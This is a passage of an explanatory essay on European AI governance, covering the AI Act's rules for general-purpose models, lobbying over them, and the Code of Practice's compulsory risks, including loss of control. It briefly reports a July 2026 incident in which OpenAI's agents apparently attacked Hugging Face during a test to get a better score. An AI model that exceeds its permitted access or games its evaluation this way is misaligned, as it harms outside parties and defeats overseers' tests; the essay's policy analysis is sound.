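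Kirchschläger's concerns are also closer to those of the people he criticises than he makes them sound. Safety researchers fear that machines might end up in charge. He fears the people who own the machines, but permanent domination of humanity by a handful of corporations would also be an existential catastrophe in Nick Bostrom's sense. He complains that yoghurt needs approval before it goes on sale while digital systems do not. He wants a United Nations agency to enforce global rules based on human rights, and such an agency could also check whether a model is safe to release.

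### The Vatican

The Catholic Church shares many of the digital humanists' beliefs about machines but has taken the warnings more seriously. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and says that only humans can be morally responsible. Julian Nida-Rümelin would agree with both.

Yet the Vatican's note says that the possible threat to the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself" demands serious attention. Its argument is based on lethal autonomous weapons, which can already find and strike targets without direct human intervention. It is "a small step" from these to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. Like the safety researchers' argument, this reasoning does not depend on machines having minds, so the Vatican can reject the idea of conscious machines and still worry about extinction.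 But it covers only weapons, not systems that pursue the wrong goal.

The note's next paragraph ranks the dangers much as the digital humanists did in July 2023. Its "more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious people will misuse the technology, as past atrocities give reason to fear. The note treats both dangers as reasons for "a clear stand" against technologies that inherently threaten human life and dignity, but it doesn't accuse anyone of causing a distraction.

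The Vatican also describes a slower loss of control. Humanity is increasingly handing over its resources to machines, and people who look to AI for meaning may come to treat it as something greater than themselves. The Vatican calls this idolatry and says humanity would end up enslaved to its own work. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague raised a comparable worry on economic grounds, describing institutions that no longer need people.

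Pope Leo XIV chose a different emphasis in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026. He warns that "new forms of dehumanisation" could overshadow human dignity (quoted in LaPresse, 2026). The Vatican summarises the text as a choice between letting technology and progress be the only principles of civilisation and putting the dignity of the person at the centre. The encyclical illustrates this choice with the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. In Genesis, the builders of Babel can no longer understand each other, which resembles the loss of a common world feared at the Vienna summit. A society could become inhuman in this way without anyone dying, so the danger in these passages differs from the one in *Antiqua et nova*.

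### Who signed the appeals of 2025

In September 2025 the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at a high-level United Nations meeting. It asks governments to agree on clear, enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, they had not done so. The call warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and that people will find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control. It also lists dangers that the digital humanists had been writing about for years, including disinformation, mass unemployment and human-rights violations.

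The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of possible prohibitions, but its organisers do not commit signatories to any particular one. Some concern what people may do with AI, such as mass surveillance, social scoring, or giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what an AI system may be able to do, such as attack critical infrastructure. Three of the examples (autonomous weapons, social scoring and AI that poses as a human) were on the list that Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann drew up for the Commission's expert group.

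The *Individual Signatories* list of the Global Call for AI Red Lines includes more of digital humanism's prominent figures than the movement's public statements would suggest. The table shows who was on the list in May 2026.

| Person | Earlier position | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hannes Werthner | First-named author of the Vienna Manifesto | Yes |
| Edward Lee | Argues that people never controlled where technology was going | Yes |
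| Sarah Spiekermann | Calls talk of superintelligence a distraction | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk | Yes |
| Erich Prem | Doubts that extinction is realistic or the most pressing problem | No |
| Julian Nida-Rümelin | Holds that computers cannot have intentions | No |
| Luciano Floridi | Considers a machine uprising wildly implausible | No |
| Virginia Dignum | Holds that AI agents do not escape | No |
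| Peter Kirchschläger | Fears domination by technology companies | No |
| Thomas Metzinger | Wanted red lines on superintelligence in 2019 | No |

Carlo Ghezzi and Moshe Vardi, also of the Vienna circle, signed, as did Catelijne Muller and Gry Hasselbalch, two former members of the expert group. The organisations on the list include the Dutch-based ALLAI and Digihumanism, a centre for AI and digital humanism, but not AlgorithmWatch or EDRi. A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement, since the person may never have been invited to sign. That may be true of Metzinger, who had asked for something very similar six years earlier.

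Kate Crawford signed the appeal even though Hoes and Gilardi trace the worry about distraction to a 2016 article in *Nature* that she wrote with the lawyer Ryan Calo. She evidently did not think the appeal would draw attention away from the harms she studies.

Seven weeks before the launch, the Austrian magazine *profil* asked Spiekermann about experts who warned of an AI apocalypse. In *profil*'s *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), she replied that none of these "gurus" had explained what in their data pointed to a coming superintelligence. She said her colleagues in computer science hardly ever believed that dead matter could come to life. She suspected some of the warners of wanting publicity, and said that talk of superintelligence was a wonderful distraction from insecure, error-ridden and expensive software. She did find it apocalyptic that 39 of 40 students in an oral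 examination could not answer a simple question because they had prepared with AI, which she had forbidden.

Spiekermann then signed an appeal saying that AI could soon far surpass human abilities. Her signature does not prove that she had changed her mind. Someone who cares mainly about surveillance or the manipulation of children could support the appeal for those reasons alone, and the organisers say that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. The appeal was broad enough for both Spiekermann and Tallinn to sign.

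The second appeal of that autumn, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is narrower. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. It has drawn more than 70,000 signatures. Its preamble mentions possible extinction, but only after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. The institute lists Mary Robinson, the former Irish president and UN human-rights commissioner, among the supporters, and Futurism's *Steves Unite* adds Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI. Robinson also signed the call for red lines.

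The condition of public consent in the call to ban superintelligence fits digital humanism, which has always held that societies should choose their technology. People who think superintelligence is impossible would also lose nothing by banning it. But signing the call would mean treating superintelligence as a serious prospect, which Spiekermann considers part of the problem, and Prem doubts that governments could enforce a ban on development at all.

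## How did rules for the most powerful models enter the EU AI Act?

The European Parliament added the rules in 2023 to a law the Commission had designed around particular uses of AI. Scholars concerned about discrimination and corporate power wanted them, and so did organisations concerned about human extinction. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules with self-regulation. The final text takes much of its wording on catastrophic dangers from documents the EU had just agreed with other governments.

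### A law about uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It based the law on EU rules for products such as lifts and medical devices, whose makers must show that a product is safe for its intended purpose before they sell it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presents the proposal as a response to the risks of "certain uses" of AI. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article in a European criminal-law journal, and the European Parliament's summary, the Commission sorted those uses by risk:

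- **Unacceptable risk.** The law would ban uses such as social scoring by governments.
- **High risk.** Developers of AI for critical infrastructure, border control or the courts would have to meet strict requirements before selling it.
- **Limited risk.** Some systems would only have to be open about what they are. A chatbot's users, for example, would have to know that they were talking to a machine.
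- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other AI would remain free of new duties.

A large language model fits badly into this scheme because its developer doesn't sell it for a particular purpose. If a small recruitment firm used such a model to build software that sorts job applications, the software would be high-risk, and the firm would have to show that the training data were suitable. But only the model's developer would have seen those data, and the 2021 text did not require the developer to help.

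In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute was already asking for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. National governments also noticed the gap before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chair of the Council of the EU, where governments negotiate EU laws, proposed leaving these systems largely outside the Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the approach. The Council's position of 6 December 2022, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems in a new Article 4b, leaving the details for later.

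### The Parliament regulates the model

The Parliament went further and drafted rules for the model itself, regardless of what anyone later built with it. Its negotiators' *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a draft from 14 April, covers "foundational models", meaning AI trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and reduce them with the help of independent experts. The model would also need appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity".

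*Corrigibility* is an AI safety term that Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California used in 2015 to describe a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The Parliament's draft did not define the word, so a court might have decided that it only required engineers to be able to fix faults. The draft also defined "large training runs" as those that need computing power above a very high threshold. A new EU AI Office would set that threshold and monitor known runs above it, an idea that AI safety researchers had also promoted.

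However, most of the draft deals with relations between companies. It justifies the new rules partly by the "power imbalance" between developers and the firms that build on their models. It would have made unfair contract terms unenforceable against small companies. It would also have required developers to collect a copy of each business customer's identity document and a promise to use the model lawfully, a requirement that the Parliament later dropped.

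On 13 April, a day before the date on the draft, more than 50 scholars and organisations published an appeal to include general-purpose AI in the Act. The AI Now Institute in New York organised it, and the signatories included Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. The signatories argued that developers should not be able to use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility for their models to customers.

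Three days after the draft, twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), in response to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. The signatories came from five political groups and included both lead negotiators on the AI Act, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. They shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements" and did not support a pause. They took the core message of the institute's call to be that powerful AI needed much more political attention.

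The twelve, who were negotiating the law, promised rules for foundation models that would steer very powerful AI in a "human-centric, safe, and trustworthy" direction. They asked the American president and the head of the Commission to convene a global summit, and called on laboratories to keep control of the AI they were building. Their text combined the language of the 2019 ethics guidelines with the concerns of AI safety researchers.

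Two parliamentary committees agreed their text on 11 May. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a law firm's analysis, called the rules for foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The adopted text still included "corrigibility" and the definition of large training runs, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces.

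### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted in full the Center for AI Safety's sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She told the Parliament that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected and that the window for guiding it responsibly was narrowing.

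She then said that the "number one priority" was to ensure that AI developed in a human-centric, transparent and responsible way. She presented the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted before the extinction debate reached Brussels, as the means to do this. She also proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one for climate change, and offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models. Someone who believed that extinction was a near-term danger might have hesitated to make that last offer. Four years earlier, a footnote in the expert group's guidelines had recorded that many people considered such long-term concerns unrealistic. The speech shows that the warning had since become respectable enough for the head of the Commission to repeat, but not that it changed what she wanted to do.

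### The dispute of November 2023

By autumn the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text in three-way talks known as trilogues. On 10 November a meeting broke down because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. A week later the three governments agreed a joint paper. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of what they considered untested norms. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of how a model works and its limits.

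The governments' main argument, quoted by TechInformed, was that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. This was close to the Commission's original design, so the three could fairly present themselves as defenders of the 2021 approach. They also wanted to protect Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, Europe's best hopes of competing with OpenAI. Both companies lobbied against the Parliament's rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. The companies' economic argument had some merit, since a fixed compliance cost is harder for a start-up to bear than for a giant. But it supports exempting small developers, and the negotiators were already discussing stricter rules for only the largest models.

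Vienna's Digital Humanism Initiative argued against self-regulation, which it said had failed with social media and would fail with AI for the same reasons. Its *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* warned that the three-way talks might leave critical parts of the law unenforceable "at the insistence of some Member States", and that self-regulation by a few powerful companies would then be the only alternative. The Initiative compared the Act to the rules that had made food, medicine and aircraft safer, and wanted it to protect citizens and democracy from false information, manipulative algorithms and cybercrime. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control.

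The statement describes the law carelessly. It asks people to support the Act "as proposed by the European Commission and supported by the European Parliament", but the Commission's proposal contained no rules for foundation models, so anyone who wanted such rules had to support the Parliament's version. The statement also seems slightly at odds with Erich Prem's later view that governments can realistically control how people use AI but perhaps not how companies develop it. The two positions are compatible, because the Parliament's rules applied once a developer put a model on the market and did not forbid any research.

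AI safety organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, also campaigned for binding rules. The Future Society, a think tank, had proposed a tiered system in September, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. These groups thought that some dangers are present in a model before anyone applies it. A hospital that buys software for sorting emergency patients can test how well it sorts them, but it will probably never check whether the underlying model can write malware, and only the developer can remove that ability.

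The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a developer's own test, which counts against the three governments' position on this point. It is less clear whether the digital humanists' comparison with social media has held up, because it was a prediction about how companies behave under voluntary rules, and Europe did not try voluntary rules alone.

### How the negotiators settled it

On 28 November the Council's Spanish presidency circulated a compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), which merged the Council's Article 4b with the Parliament's model rules. The presidency told governments that the new provisions contained "only very limited obligations". Developers would have to show that they complied, either by following a code of practice or in another way.

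The compromise gave the three governments their codes and gave the Parliament legal duties behind them. Under the governments' paper, a company that ignored the code would have faced no consequences at first. Under the compromise, it would still have to satisfy the Commission.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks, then spent several weeks finishing the text. It changed between the November draft and the final Act.

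| Subject | Council draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that triggers the stricter rules | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Use by 10,000 businesses in the EU | Enough by itself to trigger them | One criterion that the Commission weighs |
| What systemic risk threatens | Products, capital, services, society, national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society |
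| Stages whose risks developers must assess | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | Development, placing on the market, use |
| Who must evaluate models | Developers of all general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk, who must also try to provoke failures |

Lowering the threshold had the largest practical effect. In December 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra had probably passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but no released model was thought to have passed 10<sup>26</sup>, so the draft's computing test would at first have covered none. Adding fundamental rights to the definition addressed a concern of the rights organisations, and adding development addressed a concern of the safety researchers.

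France remained unhappy, and three days after the deal President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. This annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard for months that Europe needed lighter rules to stay independent of American companies. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

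### How the final rules work

The Act uses an ordinary definition of *risk*, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3*: the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Combining the two does not have to mean multiplying them, so a regulator may treat a very severe but improbable harm as serious without calculating expected deaths, and may do the same for a mild but frequent harm.

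*Systemic risk* is narrower. A risk has to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
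3. It can spread on a large scale along the value chain, which is the series of companies that build on a model and sell to one another.

If a model used by 3,000 recruitment tools discriminates against older applicants, the harm affects a fundamental right and spreads down the chain, so it meets the second and third conditions. It probably fails the first, because much weaker models discriminate as well. The risk from a model that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hospital software fits all three more easily. The definition therefore suits the safety researchers' examples better than those of the rights organisations, even though it names fundamental rights.

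The first condition also shifts as the best models improve. If the best models of 2030 are far ahead of today's, a model with today's abilities may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, although it will be as dangerous as it is now. Hospitals may be better defended by then, which would partly justify this, but the definition doesn't depend on whether they are.

The Act gives regulators a simpler initial test based on computation. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the provision, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each completing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would perform 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in total and reach the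 threshold in about 23 days. It would take about 230 days to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the Council's draft.

A threshold based on computation has the advantage that a developer knows how much computation a model will take before the model is finished, when nobody can yet test what it can do. But computation is a rough guide to danger. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the threshold. The threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper.

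The Act has ways to correct for both problems. The Commission can classify a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary. In 2026 the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

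Developers of all general-purpose models have to document them, give information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models have systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the start of the article, and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists all four:

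- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks;
- track serious incidents, report them and deal with them;
- protect the model adequately against cyberattacks.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, but Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model with systemic risk. A company that sells such a model must therefore consider what might go wrong while building it, but a model that never leaves the company may not be covered at all. Many safety researchers think the most dangerous period could come before release, when a laboratory is using its strongest model to do its own research.

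The Act mentions loss of control in Recital 110, but not in Article 55. Recitals guide how courts and officials interpret the Act but create no duties themselves. Recital 110 says that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic values. A developer assessing systemic risk can therefore hardly ignore loss of control, though the recital does not say how much effort it deserves.

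### Where the wording came from

An organisation that wanted a rule may have had nothing to do with its enactment. To test a claim of influence, it helps to check whether one text reuses wording from another, whether the same people worked on both, and whether the dates fit.

The ethics guidelines left the clearest mark on the Act's general principles. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of its June 2023 position, lists six principles for all AI, including general-purpose systems. These are the expert group's seven requirements without accountability, and their names are almost unchanged. The Parliament wanted everyone covered by the Act to make every effort to follow them. The European Union's final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists all seven, but only in a non-binding recital. Another recital says the rules for high-risk systems should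 take the guidelines into account. Those rules turned the group's ideas on data, transparency and human oversight into detailed duties.

The same Act describes AI as "a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". The Commission had used nearly the same phrase in its 2021 memorandum and in the policy paper it published alongside the guidelines in April 2019.

Recital 110 has a different origin. Its phrase about control and alignment comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the British AI safety summit on 1 November 2023. Its passages on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. That code borrowed from voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made at the White House in July. The companies'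 list already covered both bias and discrimination and self-replicating models, so the Act's drafters did not have to combine the two sets of concerns themselves.

AI safety ideas therefore reached the Act mostly through companies and governments that had adopted them. The final text omits "corrigibility", the term borrowed directly, and the definition of large training runs, although the definition's central idea survives in the computing threshold. The Council's draft used the same figure, 10<sup>26</sup>, as an American executive order of 30 October 2023.

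Other parts owe little to either movement. Parliament added the definition of risk, which matches the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The reference to actual or foreseeable negative effects resembles the Digital Services Act of 2022, which required the largest online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". That act gives the digital humanists' concerns an indirect route into the model rules, because lawmakers wrote it in response to the social media harms that the Vienna Manifesto had described.

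DG Connect, the Commission department that organised the expert group, also drafted the AI Act, which helps to explain how the guidelines' language entered the law. The Commission took part in the G7 talks, and von der Leyen attended the Bletchley summit, so officials who knew the G7 and Bletchley texts were in the final negotiations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was in the expert group, but the group's work ended in 2020, well before the Parliament took up foundation models. His membership is therefore poor evidence that he influenced rules written three years later.

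The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. Eight days earlier, the Brussels press had reported that Tudorache and Benifei were circulating rules for general-purpose AI, including outside audits of a model's corrigibility. The letter cannot have started that work, though the twelve legislators' reply shows that it gave them an occasion to draw attention to the work. The extinction statement came on 30 May, after the committees had agreed their text, so it cannot explain the Parliament's model rules either. It could have affected events that summer and autumn, when the Commission was negotiating the G7 code.

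The digital humanists' statement came last and supported rules that others had already written. It may have encouraged wavering governments, but it supplied none of the text. ChatGPT explains the change of pace in early 2023 better than any campaign does. Millions of Europeans were using a product that did not fit properly into the Commission's risk tiers, and legislators could see this without help from philosophers or safety researchers.

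### Money and access

Companies had far more resources in Brussels than anybody else. In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, added up companies' declarations in the EU's transparency register and found that the digital industry was spending €113 million a year on lobbying the EU across all subjects. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them, civil-society organisations in 12 and academics in one.

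Some of this lobbying concerned model rules directly. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The Parliament did not classify such models as high-risk and gave them a separate, lighter set of duties. Later in June, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault signed an open letter against the Parliament's plans for foundation models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement in May. OpenAI could consistently believe that its technology was dangerous and object to a particular law, but legislators had reason to notice that it spent its lobbying time on the objections.

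Safety organisations also have a lot of money, though little of it was for Brussels. Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American foundation close to effective altruism, had given to AI safety research by 2023. That figure is a worldwide total over several years, so it isn't comparable with the €113 million the industry spends on lobbying each year. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The institute employs policy staff who work on the EU and runs one of the most widely used websites on the AI Act, which the institute's critics also consult.

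AlgorithmWatch's most specific example of influence comes from the United States, where Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows how a foundation can gain access to lawmakers, but not that this happened in Brussels or that the adviser influenced Heinrich's decisions.

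The rights organisations' spending is harder to add up because dozens of them hold separate foundation grants, which pay for research and court cases as well as lobbying. Vienna's digital humanists had the smallest budgets. The WWTF's two main research rounds, in 2020 and 2023, came to at least €3.5 million, less than the digital industry spent on lobbying in two weeks. Nearly all of the WWTF money paid for academic projects.

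If money alone had decided the outcome, the duties for models would have disappeared in November 2023. The companies did win some concessions. The Parliament had wanted independent experts to help evaluate every foundation model, as both safety researchers and rights organisations had asked, but Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and allows them to do it themselves.

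## Which dangers must developers assess under the EU's Code of Practice?

Developers who follow the Code must assess four dangers in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a longer list that includes discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democracy, but they have to fully assess only those they conclude are systemic risks of the model. In its 2019 guidelines, the Commission's expert group had ranked the second group of dangers above the first.

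### What the Code is

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves open how. The Code sets out one way to do so. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, AI safety experts and civil-society organisations, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

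Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of losing control of AI, led the experts' working group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on assessing risk. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies manage risk internally. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and received 1,117 written submissions. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

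Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models have systemic risk. The chairs wrote in a closing statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents as a way to reduce paperwork and gain legal certainty. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Other companies must prove compliance by different means.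 Following the Code is strong evidence of compliance but, according to its own text, not conclusive.

### The four compulsory dangers

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe the four dangers roughly as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon.
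- **Loss of control.** The danger is of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

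A model can meet the definition of loss of control without having a will or a mind, so signatories must assess this risk even if they accept Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that computers have no intentions. The word "reliably" in the definition also sets a demanding standard, since an agent that obeyed nine out of ten stop commands would fail it. Samwald and colleagues list possible causes that include misalignment with human intent or values, self-improvement, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The expert group described some of the same causes in its 2018 draft but later cut them.

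In the December 2024 draft, the chairs used older EU vocabulary and renamed the danger "loss of human oversight". They changed it back in March 2025 because stakeholders found the original label clearer. The March definition covered only failures that might lead to large-scale threats or to another systemic risk. The final definition drops that condition, although the Act still requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact.

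### From finding a danger to accepting it

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to go through four steps:

1. **Identify.** The developer lists the risks that the model could create, decides which of them are systemic, and adds the four compulsory ones. For each it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside evidence, tests the model, traces the paths to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
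3. **Decide.** It compares the result with limits that it set in advance. For the four compulsory dangers these must be measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
4. **Act.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, strengthen its safeguards and start again.

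The Code accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking. This avoids part of Virginia Dignum's objection to putting percentages on extinction risk. A developer therefore cannot leave loss of control out of its assessment simply because nobody can measure its probability.

A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. As under the 2019 guidelines, the company makes this judgement itself, but it must now justify its risk limits to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also explain why if no independent evaluator took part in the testing. This requirement restores some of the outside scrutiny that the Parliament wanted in 2023.

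AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code improves on companies' existing methods of finding risks because it requires developers to examine a model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its abilities. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this, since knowing that OpenAI's agents could hack would not have been enough to predict that they would attack an outside company to get a better score.

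### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The treatment of each danger changed across the drafts. In the table, "must consider" means the developer has to take the danger into account when drawing up its list, but has to assess it in full only if it judges the risk systemic.

| Danger | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
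| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Must assess | Must assess | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Loss of privacy | May add | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Child abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Left open | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Harm to democracy by means other than manipulation | May add | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |

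Discrimination was the only one of these dangers dropped from the compulsory list. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included it with little explanation. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, explained that a biased model could pass illegal patterns on to many systems built on it. Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration".

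Developers must still assess some harms to democracy because the final definition of manipulation mentions democratic processes. A model that could persuade thousands of people not to vote would fall under it. The Vienna summit's fear that voters would stop believing anything fits less well, because that could happen without anyone persuading them of anything in particular. A developer would probably find this danger only on the longer list, under false content or democratic processes.

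Politicians who had negotiated the law objected to the March draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Brando Benifei had negotiated for the Parliament and Carme Artigas for the national governments. The letter's signatories raised the possibility of a leading developer adopting extreme political positions or helping a foreign power to interfere in an election.

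Rights organisations agreed with them. A joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected that the chairs had also downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. CAIDP, a Washington research centre that took part in the drafting, objected on grounds of discrimination, privacy and democracy. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe told Euronews (2025) that addressing the most serious risks to rights "would remain optional".

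The March draft still required developers to assess any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the most advanced abilities, so "entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration. But the chairs had encouraged the critics' reading by writing, in their summary of changes, that the chapter left room for risks that developers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

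The legal dispute is over whether a risk must be specific to the most advanced models for developers to have to assess it. Benifei and colleagues argue that this condition only determines which models the rules cover, and that the developer of a covered model must assess every risk to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The Act's wording weakens their case, because its definition of systemic risk applies the condition to the risk itself. Recital 110 gives them better support because it lists bias among the dangers. Both readings are defensible, and no court had settled the question when the chairs had to choose.

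The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that the draft departed from an international consensus, since the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. The comparison is awkward for Bengio, but it is a weak legal argument because the report uses "systemic" for broad effects on society, while the Act defines the word more narrowly.

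### The chairs' reply

The chairs replied in the March draft that the risks they had moved were serious but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, the EU's data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for instance, has duties under the high-risk rules whichever model it uses.

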